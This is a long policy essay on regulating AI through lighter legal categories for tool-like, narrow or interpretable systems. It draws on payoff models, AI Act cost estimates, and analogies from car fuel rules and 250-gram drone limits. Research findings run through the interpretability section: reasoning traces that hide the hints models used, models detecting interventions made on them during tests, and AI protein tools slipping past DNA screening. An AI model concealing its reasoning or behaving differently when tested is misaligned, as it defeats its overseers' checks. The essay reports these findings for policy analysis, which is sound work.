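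Even a finished Scientist AI could help someone design a weapon or write propaganda. The safety argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also doesn't cover honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. A user could build such a system fairly easily by putting the predictor in a wrapper like those hobbyists built for GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but they say technical measures also need support from law.

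### Would tools stay tools?

The argument over whether to build tools or agents is older than large language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, an AI safety organisation, for overlooking tools. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. He argued that a far more intelligent system could work the same way, by showing its recommended plan, the reasons for it and the alternatives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that people could not safely follow a plan too complicated for them to check.

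Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, objected on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, so a competitor's agent will be faster and cheaper. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because decisions about what data to collect, what to compute next and when to run an experiment are themselves actions, which a system can learn to choose well.

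Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, thought AI could have broad abilities without being a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. One might translate a contract, another might design a circuit, and others could develop better services. People could build a general agent from these services, but they would not need one to get most of the benefits.

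Commercial developments have favoured Branwen's view. By 2025 the leading companies were competing to build general agents, and Bengio and colleagues name profit and military rivalry among the causes. This suggests that companies will not choose services unprompted, though it does not refute Drexler's claim that services could do the work. A regulatory category meant to favour tools would have to burden them much less than agents to outweigh what customers will pay for an agent.

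Removing agency mainly reduces the danger that a system will resist correction or cause damage through a long series of unchecked actions. It does little to stop people from misusing a passive system's answers. The protection also ends once someone connects the model to a program that can act.

### Narrow systems with dangerous specialities

Narrow systems are more predictable because developers can test a larger share of the situations they will face. Bengio and colleagues think some narrow agents, such as a robot that handles samples for drug discovery, could operate safely if their knowledge and available actions were limited to one field. But they warn that several narrow systems might collude.

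A narrow AI system can still be dangerous. Biological design models learn from large collections of proteins or genomes and propose new ones with properties that a scientist specifies. They cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing emails, and most act only when prompted. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues report using models of this kind to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs in a laboratory, and 16 worked. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, and the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people from the training data, but the result shows that a narrow model can now design working viruses.

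The same abilities can weaken existing safeguards. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. A Microsoft-led team found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*). After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The team ran the study entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

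The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, cites an assessment that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could copy and modify them. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to turn a design into a weapon. Jonas Sandbrink suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023) that chatbots mainly help less skilled people do what experts already can, whereas design tools may let experts cause greater harm.

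A law that favours narrow systems would therefore reduce surprises without limiting how bad the worst outcome could be. Aguirre's exception for expert virology systems addresses this problem. Without the exception, a developer could face lighter duties for building the kind of model that most worries biosecurity experts.

### Interpretable models and the question of accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that when a second method is used to explain a complex model's outputs, its explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if they always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. If the explanations are wrong in one case out of ten, a defendant or patient can't tell whether theirs is that case.

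She illustrates the alternative with software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS, a commercial product used in American courts, has a secret formula that can use more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and her collaborators produced a short list of rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Anyone can apply these rules by hand. Being readable doesn't make them fairer, but it makes them easier to challenge, because anyone can see that they treat young men and young women differently, which a court might find unacceptable.

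Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. When a dataset contains meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure, many models often perform almost equally well, and she thinks at least one is likely to be simple. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) tested this by comparing seven types of interpretable model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off.

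*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) shows why a readable model can be safer. It compares models that predict deaths from pneumonia, scoring each by how often it ranked a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. An interpretable model scored about 0.86, and a random forest, which is harder to read, scored about 0.85. The interpretable model also revealed that asthma looked protective in the data. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home. Doctors could find and remove this error, which could have stayed hidden in a neural network.

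The evidence is less favourable for images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a model that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with examples it has learned. The model was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary neural networks on which it was based. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable for some medical uses. No such comparison is possible for general conversation or programming, because nobody has built a model that can do the work of a large language model and that a person can follow from start to finish.

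### How far people can read large language models

Researchers can explain some of what happens inside a large model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with more interpretable components, then traced how these contributed to an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the model identify Texas before it reached Austin. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total and another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one. This tracing gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

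The written reasoning that many models produce before answering is easier to read, but it can be just as misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

To check what part of a model does, researchers often change the activity inside it and watch how the output changes. According to LawZero's summary, Fornasiere and colleagues found in 2026 that models of moderate size could tell which sentence such a change had been applied to, often with perfect accuracy. If a model can detect the change, its response may partly be a reaction to the test.

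Be Giant reports that, as of November 2026, even the companies that build the leading models do not fully understand how those models work. Scientist AI would not completely remove this difficulty. It would explain its predictions in sentences, but its neural network might contain information that no sentence captures.

Interpretability helps people find mistakes and discrimination in small models, if someone looks for them and has the power to act. Interpretability does not stop anyone from using a well-understood model to do harm. For large language models, current methods can sometimes reveal a problem but cannot show that none exists. For now, a legal category for interpretable AI would cover many programs that sort patients or defendants, but chatbot developers would have no realistic way to qualify.

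## How a lighter category changes a developer's choice

The company with the CV-ranking software can comply, redesign the product, relabel it or leave the market. Its choice depends on a few costs, and a regulator controls only some of them.

### The four payoffs

Call the ranking software design A and the safer CV-formatting tool design B. Before the costs below, A would earn V_A and B would earn V_B. Turning A into B costs K. Complying costs C_H in the heavier category and C_L in the lighter one, so the burden difference is C_H − C_L. Relabelling A costs L, mostly for new sales material and legal advice. It also carries a probability p that an authority will catch the company, which would then lose F in sales and any fine.

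| Response | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Comply | V_A − C_H |
| Redesign | V_B − C_L − K |
| Relabel | V_A − C_L − L − pF |
| Leave | 0 |

Redesign pays better than compliance when V_B − C_L − K is greater than V_A − C_H. Rearranging gives

V_A − V_B + K < C_H − C_L

The left side is the full cost of redesign, meaning the earnings the company gives up plus the engineering work. The company redesigns only if that cost is smaller than the burden difference.

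Redesign pays better than relabelling when V_B − C_L − K is greater than V_A − C_L − L − pF. C_L cancels, which leaves

V_A − V_B + K < L + pF

C_L drops out of the second condition because a company that relabels also gets the lighter duties. A regulator that makes the favoured category even lighter therefore rewards honest and dishonest entrants equally. C_H does not appear in the second condition either, so heavier duties on design A cannot make redesign more attractive than relabelling.

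### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs €300,000 in the heavier category and €20,000 in the lighter one. Design A would earn €500,000 and design B €350,000, a gap of €150,000. Redesign costs €50,000, relabelling costs €10,000, and the penalty is €5 million.

| Response | Payoff if p is 2% | Payoff if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Redesign | €280,000 | €280,000 |
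| Relabel | €370,000 | −€30,000 |
| Leave | €0 | €0 |

The full cost of redesign is €200,000, which is €80,000 less than the burden difference, so the company would rather redesign than comply. It would rather redesign than relabel only if

200,000 < 10,000 + 5,000,000p

which means p must exceed 3.8%. If authorities catch fewer than about one in 26 relabelled products, relabelling is the most profitable choice. Some companies obey the law even when cheating would pay, so the threshold describes the incentive and does not predict what every firm will do.

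The threshold is higher for a company that could never pay the penalty. If its assets are worth €2 million, it cannot lose more than that, so p has to exceed 9.5% before redesign is the better choice. Raising the fine further would make no difference to this company, though more inspections would.

Raising the duties on design A can even backfire. Suppose the full cost of redesign is €350,000 and p is 6%, so relabelling has an expected cost of €310,000. With a burden difference of €280,000, the company complies. If the regulator then adds €100,000 of duties to the heavier category to encourage redesign, complying costs €380,000, which makes it the most expensive of the three options. Relabelling is now the cheapest, so a company that was obeying the law dishonestly relabels design A instead of building design B.

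Reducing the cost of redesign helps in both comparisons. A government could pay for shared technical standards, which would lower K, or buy design B for its own offices, which would raise V_B. It could also ask companies to prove that they belong in the lighter category. If this proof cost an honest company €60,000 in the original example, the burden difference would fall to €220,000, which is still enough to make redesign worthwhile. A company that relabelled would have to fabricate the same evidence, which would probably cost it more and make it easier to catch.

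The lighter category also affects which companies leave the market. If the gap between the designs stays at €150,000 and relabelling is too risky, the company withdraws when design A would earn less than €220,000. Without a lighter category, it would withdraw when design A would earn less than €300,000. Some small products therefore stay on the market in a safer form, if design B really is safer.

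### What compliance with the AI Act might cost

The €300,000 in the example is near the top of a published range. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that a firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one high-risk product. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German start-ups, still uses this estimate.

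Renda and colleagues based their figures on the time staff would spend on the activities the law required. They separately estimated the cost of five sets of duties (training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy) and the cost of conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that it has met its duties. The range for a 50-person firm comes from the chapter on conformity assessment, so it may leave out much of the technical work. They finished in April 2021, when the Act was only a proposal and nobody could yet observe a company complying with it.

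The range is wide enough to change the decision in the worked example. At €319,000, the burden difference is €299,000, more than the €200,000 cost of redesign, so the company redesigns. At €216,000, the difference is €196,000, slightly less than the cost of redesign, so the company complies.

A dispute over the study began within months. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000 per high-risk product, about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, call a "high-profile US lobbyist".

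CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Its researchers had estimated that a quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. They suspected that Mueller had added the two highest figures together. A company that already had such a system would avoid most of the expense, and one that built it for a first product could reuse it for a second.

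Mueller's total for the whole economy had a more serious flaw. The think tank CEPS had estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, but only if the system was high-risk and its developer did none of the required work already. CEPS assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk, and it believed Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment. His figure for a single small business is easier to defend. Under the study's highest assumptions, a start-up with no quality management system could face a bill of up to roughly €400,000, though that would not be typical.

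Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, show how much estimates of compliance costs depend on the method. They modelled a company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million. When they treated compliance as a fixed share of the value of the company's AI, it cost €3,977,779 and required about 71 full-time staff, more than the company's total number of developers. When they instead added up the software subscriptions and work involved, the cost fell to €301,200. Help from publicly supported innovation hubs reduced it to €229,444. The highest figure is implausible, since few firms would need to assign almost half their employees to compliance. The other two are close to the original range, but they also come from a model rather than a real company's accounts.

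How strongly a lighter category encourages a firm to change its design depends on how much that firm would save by switching. A maker of medical software that already documents and tests everything might save very little, so it would probably keep its high-risk design. A company new to regulated markets would save far more. The lighter category therefore gives the strongest incentive to the firms with the least experience of regulation, which may or may not be the firms with the most dangerous products.

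### Whom a burden of this size can move

Median funding among the German companies in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the risk category. A €300,000 bill for one high-risk product could therefore use up between an eighth and a fifth of all the money a typical start-up had raised. A founder who could avoid that bill by dropping a feature would have good reason to consider it, and might do so before writing any code, when K is close to zero.

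For a frontier developer, by contrast, the €280,000 burden difference in the example is small. It is about 0.03% of the $1 billion in annual spending on advanced AI research that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested as the threshold for regulating such companies. If customers would pay such a company €50 million more for an agent than for a chatbot built on the same model, it would accept the extra duties and sell the agent, even if they cost a hundred times as much.

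Delay could change a developer's choice. A product that brings in €1.2 billion a year loses about €100 million in sales for every month it waits for approval. If agents had to wait three months and chatbots could go on sale at once, the delay would cost more than any plausible bill for paperwork. Strict liability or a cap on computing power could also affect the choice, because the burden of each grows with the size of the system or the harm it does. Fines can also grow with the size of the company. According to Pellegrino and colleagues, the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act set maximum fines at between 2% and 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, depending on the offence. Fines on that scale give a large company a strong reason not to relabel, but they do not make it prefer design B to compliance.

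Duties with a fixed cost may therefore steer small companies toward the lighter category without changing what the largest ones build. If so, the riskier designs would still be built, but mainly by companies that can afford to comply. That would be worrying unless the duties make those designs safe.

### What 628 German start-ups can and cannot show

The appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to find out how many companies the heavier category would cover. Its researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product material of 628 German start-ups. They assigned each use a legal category by a vote among five language models' answers, and human reviewers then checked the results. The researchers gave each company the category of its riskiest product.

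They could not classify 69 of the companies, usually because the public description left out something important. For example, battery-monitoring software might be high-risk or unregulated, depending on whether it performs a safety function. Of the remaining 559 companies, 142 (25.4%) had a high-risk product, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

The institute contrasts its 25.4% with the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the institute's figure is a share of companies, not applications, and the start-ups had about four uses of AI each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread randomly, about a quarter of the companies would have at least one, so the two figures may not conflict. A company with one high-risk use is probably more likely to have another, which would put the share of uses above 7%.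 The study also ignored the Article 6(3) filter, so some of the 142 companies may be exempt.

Investors did not appear to penalize start-ups for being high-risk. High-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €8.7 million for those with transparency duties and €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few very large investments account for much of these averages. The institute concludes that funding does not yet reflect compliance costs, but calls the finding purely descriptive.

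The study could not have detected whether the AI Act's categories influence developers, so this result does not show that they have no influence. The funding data date from July 2024, more than three years before the first high-risk duties take effect. The researchers looked at each company once, so they could not tell a firm that had redesigned its product from one that had always sold something harmless. Founders who abandoned a high-risk idea do not appear in the data. The classifications also rely on the companies' own descriptions, which a company would change if it wanted to relabel its product.

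A proper test would follow products over time and compare those near the legal line with similar products far from it. Economists have done something like this with cars.

### Notches and sliding scales

The model so far has two categories separated by a single line. In practice, a product may be just over the line or far over it, and the rule's structure determines which products are worth changing.

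Suppose the lighter category covers agents that take at most 10 actions in a row without approval. The heavier duties again cost €280,000 more, and each action a developer removes costs it €40,000 in lost sales. A developer whose agent takes 12 actions will remove two, at a cost of €80,000. One whose agent takes 30 would lose €800,000 by cutting to 10, so it will accept the heavier duties. One whose agent takes five gains nothing by cutting to four. Agents therefore cluster at exactly 10 actions, leaving a gap from 11 to 16. This is called bunching, and DJI's 249-gram drone is a single-product example.

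If a sliding scale charged €45,000 for every unsupervised action, the developers of the five-action and 30-action agents would both have a reason to remove any action worth less than that to them. No single action would make a €280,000 difference, so a developer would gain much less from cheating slightly on a test. But someone would have to measure every product accurately, including those far from any limit. Consecutive actions, the unit in Osogami's proposal, are fairly easy to count. Nobody has a comparably simple unit for generality, which is perhaps why Aguirre's tiers depend only on whether a system is strong or weak in it.

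In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found evidence that carmakers respond very precisely to notches. The US Gas Guzzler Tax charges nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one rated at 22.4. Mandatory fuel-economy labels also create notches because they round to whole numbers, so a small improvement can raise the displayed figure by a full mile per gallon. In both cases, manufacturers adjusted their cars' ratings to just qualify for the better treatment. A car that gains a tenth of a mile per gallon saves its owner almost no fuel, so the public gets little in return for the lost tax. Some schemes that look like sliding scales, including the French system of fees and rebates for cars, have actually consisted of many notches.

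A rule can also reward the wrong trait. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied rules that aim at one characteristic of a product but adjust the requirement according to another. They write such a rule as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is the characteristic the regulator wants to improve, a is the other attribute, κ is a constant, and σ(a) sets how the requirement changes with the attribute. In Japan, e was fuel economy and a was weight, and heavier cars had an easier target. Suppose each extra 100 kilograms lowered the target by one kilometre per litre, and meeting a target that much higher would cost the manufacturer €500 per car. Adding a kilogram would then be worth €5 to the manufacturer, a subsidy for weight that no legislator voted for.

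Japan's actual rule lowered the fuel-economy target in steps as cars got heavier. Under the older version, the target fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at 1,520 kilograms. Ito and Sallee sorted the models on sale into 10-kilogram bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the steps, to estimate how many models each band would have held without the steps. They found 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted at 1,520 kilograms, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. After the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clusters, since buyers had no reason to start preferring exactly those weights then.

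Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of Japanese models heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. The manufacturers changed the cars themselves rather than just relabelling them. But extra weight increases fuel consumption, which the rule was meant to reduce, and makes a car more dangerous to everyone outside it. The economists roughly calculate that each year's new cars would cause about 100 additional deaths over their lifetimes, a loss worth around $1 billion.

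Easier targets for heavier cars make the costs of compliance more equal, because a single target would be cheap to meet for a small hatchback and very expensive for a van. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rule was more efficient than a single target if manufacturers could not trade with each other. A single target worked better still when companies that beat it could sell their surplus to companies that missed it, because trading equalised the costs without rewarding added weight.

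Replacing Japan's steps with a smooth slope would have removed the clusters but kept the subsidy for weight. Manufacturers would have had a reason to add a little weight to every car, not only to those that could reach the next threshold. The distortion would also have been harder to detect. The United States adopted a smooth rule based on the area between a car's wheels, and Ito and Sallee note that its effects are harder to identify because it has no steps.

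## The 250-gram drone: a line drawn on a measurable trait

Drone rules in the United States and Europe encourage manufacturers to reduce weight, whereas Japan's stepped fuel-economy standards encouraged carmakers to add it. The drone rules use weight as a proxy for the injuries a falling drone could cause, and they ease the requirements for drones under 250 grams. That limit came from a rough calculation made within a few weeks.

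### What a light drone may do in Europe

The EU sets technical requirements for drones in Delegated Regulation 2019/945 and the rules for flying them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947*. Most hobby flights belong to the second regulation's open category, which needs no permission in advance. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight. It may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. A pilot who wants to fly outside these conditions generally has to submit a risk assessment and wait for authorisation.

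Within the open category, manufacturers mark new drones with a class from C0 to C4, and the class determines how close to people the drone may fly.

| Class | Weight limit | Where it may fly | What the pilot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | Over uninvolved people, but never crowds | Familiarity with the manufacturer's instructions |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules of energy passed to a head it hits | Where the pilot expects not to pass over uninvolved people | Online course and a 40-question exam |
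| C2 | Under 4 kg | At least 30 m from uninvolved people, or 5 m in a low-speed mode | The same, plus practice and a second exam |
| C3 and C4 | Under 25 kg | At least 150 m from homes, businesses and recreation areas | Online course and the 40-question exam |

The pilot of a C0 drone can therefore skip the exam and fly over passers-by. Unlike C1, C2 and C3 drones, C0 drones also don't have to broadcast their identity or warn the pilot about restricted airspace.

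Weight alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a very fast drone is. A 250-gram drone flying at about 25 metres per second carries 80 joules of energy, so the EU requires home-built drones in the lightest group to stay below 19 metres per second. Anyone whose drone could transfer more than 80 joules to a person must register as an operator, whatever the drone weighs.

In Europe, operators of drones under 250 grams must still register if the drone has a camera or other sensor able to capture personal data, unless it is legally a toy. The European Commission gave privacy as the reason, and a 249-gram drone can film someone's garden as well as a heavier one can. Owners of DJI's small camera drones therefore have to register, but they don't have to take the exam.

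The camera rule is harder to apply than the weight limit because it can depend on how the owner uses the camera, which an inspector can't tell from the hardware. Britain inherited the same wording, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 14 (5)(a)(ii) Registration of UAS Operators and Certified UAS* excluded a camera used only to steer the drone, as long as it was not recording.

### Where 250 grams came from

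In October 2015 the FAA set up a task force to recommend which small drones people should have to register. Its 25 members included DJI, Parrot, Amazon, Walmart and several pilots' associations. They met for three days in November and reported that month. According to the FAA's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015), the task force considered basing exemptions on traits including speed, payload, camera and ability to fly autonomously. It chose weight because owners would find it easy to understand and apply.

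The task force started from an energy. A British military study, cited in a report by the American research organisation MITRE, gave an object carrying 80 joules a 30% chance of killing someone it hit on the head. To turn that energy into a weight, the task force imagined a drone failing in mid-air and falling until air resistance balanced its weight:

mg = ½ρSC_dV²

Here m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area facing the ground, C_d is the drag coefficient and V is the final speed. Its energy is ½mV², and combining the two equations gives

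E = m²g / (ρSC_d)

The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres, about that of a paperback, and a drag coefficient of 0.3. With these values, an energy of 80 joules corresponds to a mass of about 245 grams, which the task force gave as 250.

It then estimated how often such a drone would kill somebody on the ground:

P = S × D × F × L / T

D is the number of people per square metre, F the fraction of them outdoors, L the chance that a hit is lethal and T the average number of flight hours between failures. With a fairly dense city, a fifth of its people outdoors and a failure every 100 hours, the result was

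P = 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The task force put the actual risk in general aviation, which covers private flying, at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a thousand times higher. It judged the drone's risk acceptable.

The second calculation does little to justify 250 grams in particular. If every hit were fatal, L would rise from 0.3 to 1 and the risk would still be about 300 times lower than in general aviation, so a considerably heavier drone would have passed the same comparison. The limit depends on the choice of 80 joules and on the assumptions used to convert it to a weight.

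### The assumptions under the number

Stockwell and Schulman (2016), in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*, disputed most of those assumptions. Both worked for DJI, which stood to gain from a higher limit, but much of their argument is easy to check. They pointed out that a drag coefficient of 0.3 suits a sports car, and thought 1 was more realistic for a quadcopter because its four arms and four propellers stick out. With that change alone, a falling 250-gram drone carries about 25 joules, and a drone needs to weigh about 450 grams to reach 80 joules.

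A heavier drone is usually bigger too, and raising the area to 0.03 square metres lifts the weight limit to about 550 grams. They also cited preliminary research suggesting that as little as a third of the energy passes to the person, because a drone tends to rotate when it hits something. They concluded that a drone of 1.1 kilograms would meet the task force's standard. With an area of 0.03 square metres, the formula gives a limit of only about 950 grams, and the area has to be roughly 0.04 square metres for the limit to reach 1.1 kilograms.

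Stockwell and Schulman traced the 30% figure back through four reports to a 1968 computer model of casualties in a nuclear war. The model was based mainly on data for objects lighter than 10 grams, extrapolated to objects as heavy as 50 kilograms. It also counted 10% of superficial wounds as fatal, on the assumption that the war had destroyed the health system. Later reports copied the resulting curve without testing it.

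Stockwell and Schulman checked the curve against the bean bags and plastic rounds that police fire to subdue people. These carry about 160 to 250 joules, which the curve implies should kill 80% to 95% of the people they hit. A US Department of Justice review of 373 incidents found 782 injuries and eight deaths. The comparison makes drones look somewhat safer than they are, because the task force was concerned with blows to the head and the police figures include hits elsewhere on the body. Even so, the curve appears to greatly overestimate the risk of death.

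They proposed a limit of around two kilograms, which is less convincing because it relies more heavily on the comparison with police weapons. Neither they nor the task force had measured injuries from drones of different weights. The task force also left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them, which worried the members who represented pilots. A calculation that included damage to aircraft engines and windscreens might have produced quite a different limit.

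Stockwell and Schulman also show that a drone's weight may matter little compared with how someone flies it. They put optimistic and pessimistic values into the same risk formula and got estimates ranging from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻² deaths per hour. The low estimate roughly fits an experienced pilot in an empty park, and the high one a beginner flying a larger drone over a crowded beach.

Some task force members thought a 250-gram threshold would require people to register toys, while others wanted no exemption at all. They agreed on 250 grams for registration only, and advised the FAA not to base flying restrictions on it unless safety required that. Within five months, a second FAA committee had proposed flying restrictions based on the same threshold. *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016) describes the committee's four proposed categories for flights over people, the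 first of which covered drones of up to 250 grams.

European regulators put the figure into draft rules that August. In the final version, the European Commission cited unnamed "studies" showing that drones of 250 grams or more posed risks to security, whereas the original calculation was about head injuries. Drones can also qualify for the EU's C1 class either by weighing less than 900 grams or by being shown to transfer less than 80 joules in an impact. That is hard to reconcile with a 250-gram limit based on the same energy.

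### Designing to 249 grams

Manufacturers could design drones to meet the 250-gram limit, even though the calculation behind it was rough. DJI released the 249-gram Mavic Mini in 2019 and kept its later Mini models at the same weight. Japan's limit was then 200 grams, so DJI made a 199-gram version with a smaller battery, which cut the maximum flight time from 30 minutes to 18. Customers there got a drone in the favoured category but had to accept shorter flights.

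Almost any accessory will put a 249-gram drone over the limit. DJI sold a larger battery for its Mini 3 Pro that extended the flight time from 34 minutes to 47 but took the drone to about 290 grams. Adding propeller guards also moves such a drone into the heavier category, even though the guards protect people from the blades.

Under the EU rules, the manufacturer declares the maximum weight at which its drone can fly, and the pilot must make sure that attachments do not take the drone over the limit for its class. The manufacturer's declaration is a form of self-classification, but an inspector can check it with a kitchen scale. No comparable tool exists for measuring the autonomy of an AI system.

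DJI redesigned its drone rather than relabelling it, and a 249-gram drone hits people less hard than the same drone with 300 extra grams of battery and casing. The benefit to the public is less certain, because the looser rules for lighter drones also change how people fly. Pilots may fly a C0 drone over strangers but should avoid doing so with a C1 drone. If a lighter drone is half as likely to kill someone it hits but spends twice as long above people, the overall risk of a death does not fall.

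There is also no good evidence of how many drones the limit has changed. Drone registers don't allow the kind of count that Ito and Sallee made of Japanese cars. The EU requires registers to record an operator's name, contact details and insurance, but not the model or weight of an ordinary drone. The US task force likewise recommended registering owners without asking what they flew. Drones that are exempt because of their weight may not appear in a register. The case for bunching therefore rests on product specifications and Schulman's account of DJI's aims. These are persuasive about DJI but offer little evidence about the rest of the market, or about what buyers would have chosen without the limit.

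### Moving the line to 100 grams

Japan lowered its threshold to 100 grams in June 2022 and required owners to register every drone above it. The 199-gram version lost its legal advantage, so DJI sold its newer Mini models there at the same 249 grams as elsewhere. DJI did not make a 99-gram Mini, presumably because a good camera, a stabiliser and a useful battery do not yet fit into that weight.

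Britain followed in January 2026, lowering the weight at which drone pilots must pass a free online theory test from 250 grams to 100. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* gives the number of people affected as both "over 500,000" and "up to 500,000". Either figure suggests that many people were flying drones between the two weights.

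Operator registration works differently. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Article 14 Registration of UAS operators and certified UAS* requires it for any drone weighing 250 grams or more, and for camera drones weighing 100 grams or more. The camera rule previously had no minimum weight, so owners of camera drones under 100 grams no longer have to register. The change also added a test for owners of DJI's Minis.

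Manufacturers in Britain still gain something by keeping a drone under the old 250-gram line, but less than before. Drones between 100 and 250 grams remain in the lightest class, UK0, and the technology magazine T3 lists only the heavier classes UK1, UK2 and UK3 among the new models that had to broadcast their identity from January. Crossing 100 grams mostly adds a free test, which is probably too small a burden to make anyone redesign a drone that would otherwise weigh 249 grams.

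The EU may go further. In February, the European Commission promised in its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) to extend registration and identification to all drones above 100 grams. By June the EU's aviation safety agency had drafted the legal text, and DroneXL (2026) expected it to bring almost every camera drone under requirements for registration, training and remote identification. Owners of most of those drones already have to register because of the camera, so only the training and remote identification requirements would be new to them. The plans were still proposals in late September, when Fred (2026) wrote about them in *Réglementation européenne* on the French site Helicomicro.

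Preventing injury cannot be the main reason for a limit this low. On the task force's assumptions about area and drag, a falling 100-gram drone carries about 13 joules, a sixth of the energy that worried the task force in 2015. The Commission is concerned about drones that disrupt airports, come close to passenger aircraft or appear over power stations, and it notes that basic shop-bought models can do this. These dangers depend very little on weight. A light drone can close a runway as effectively as a heavy one, because the airport has to react before anyone knows the drone's weight.

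Lowering the limit brings more drones into the system without making weight a better indicator of hostile use. The more direct measure in the Commission's plan, as Unmanned Airspace reports it, would prevent drones from taking off until someone enters an operator's identification number. That could catch careless owners who never registered, but somebody planning an attack could enter another person's number or build a drone without the lock.

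## CO2-based car taxes and Europe's diesel boom

A drone's weight is only a rough guide to how badly it could hurt someone. European car taxes used a measure much closer to the harm that concerned legislators, the grams of carbon dioxide a car emits per kilometre. But many of the cars with low CO2 emissions were diesels, which emit far more nitrogen oxides than petrol cars. These gases contribute to smog, and studies have linked them to childhood asthma.

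In the early 1990s, diesels made up about 10% to 15% of new cars in Europe. The share reached 58% in 2011, close to its peak (Cames and Helmers, 2013, *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom*). By 2024 it had fallen to about 12%. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2017) thinks that Volkswagen's emissions scandal probably sped up the decline, but that costlier exhaust treatment, better petrol cars and threatened city bans would have caused it anyway.

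### Why a diesel emits less CO2 and more nitrogen oxides

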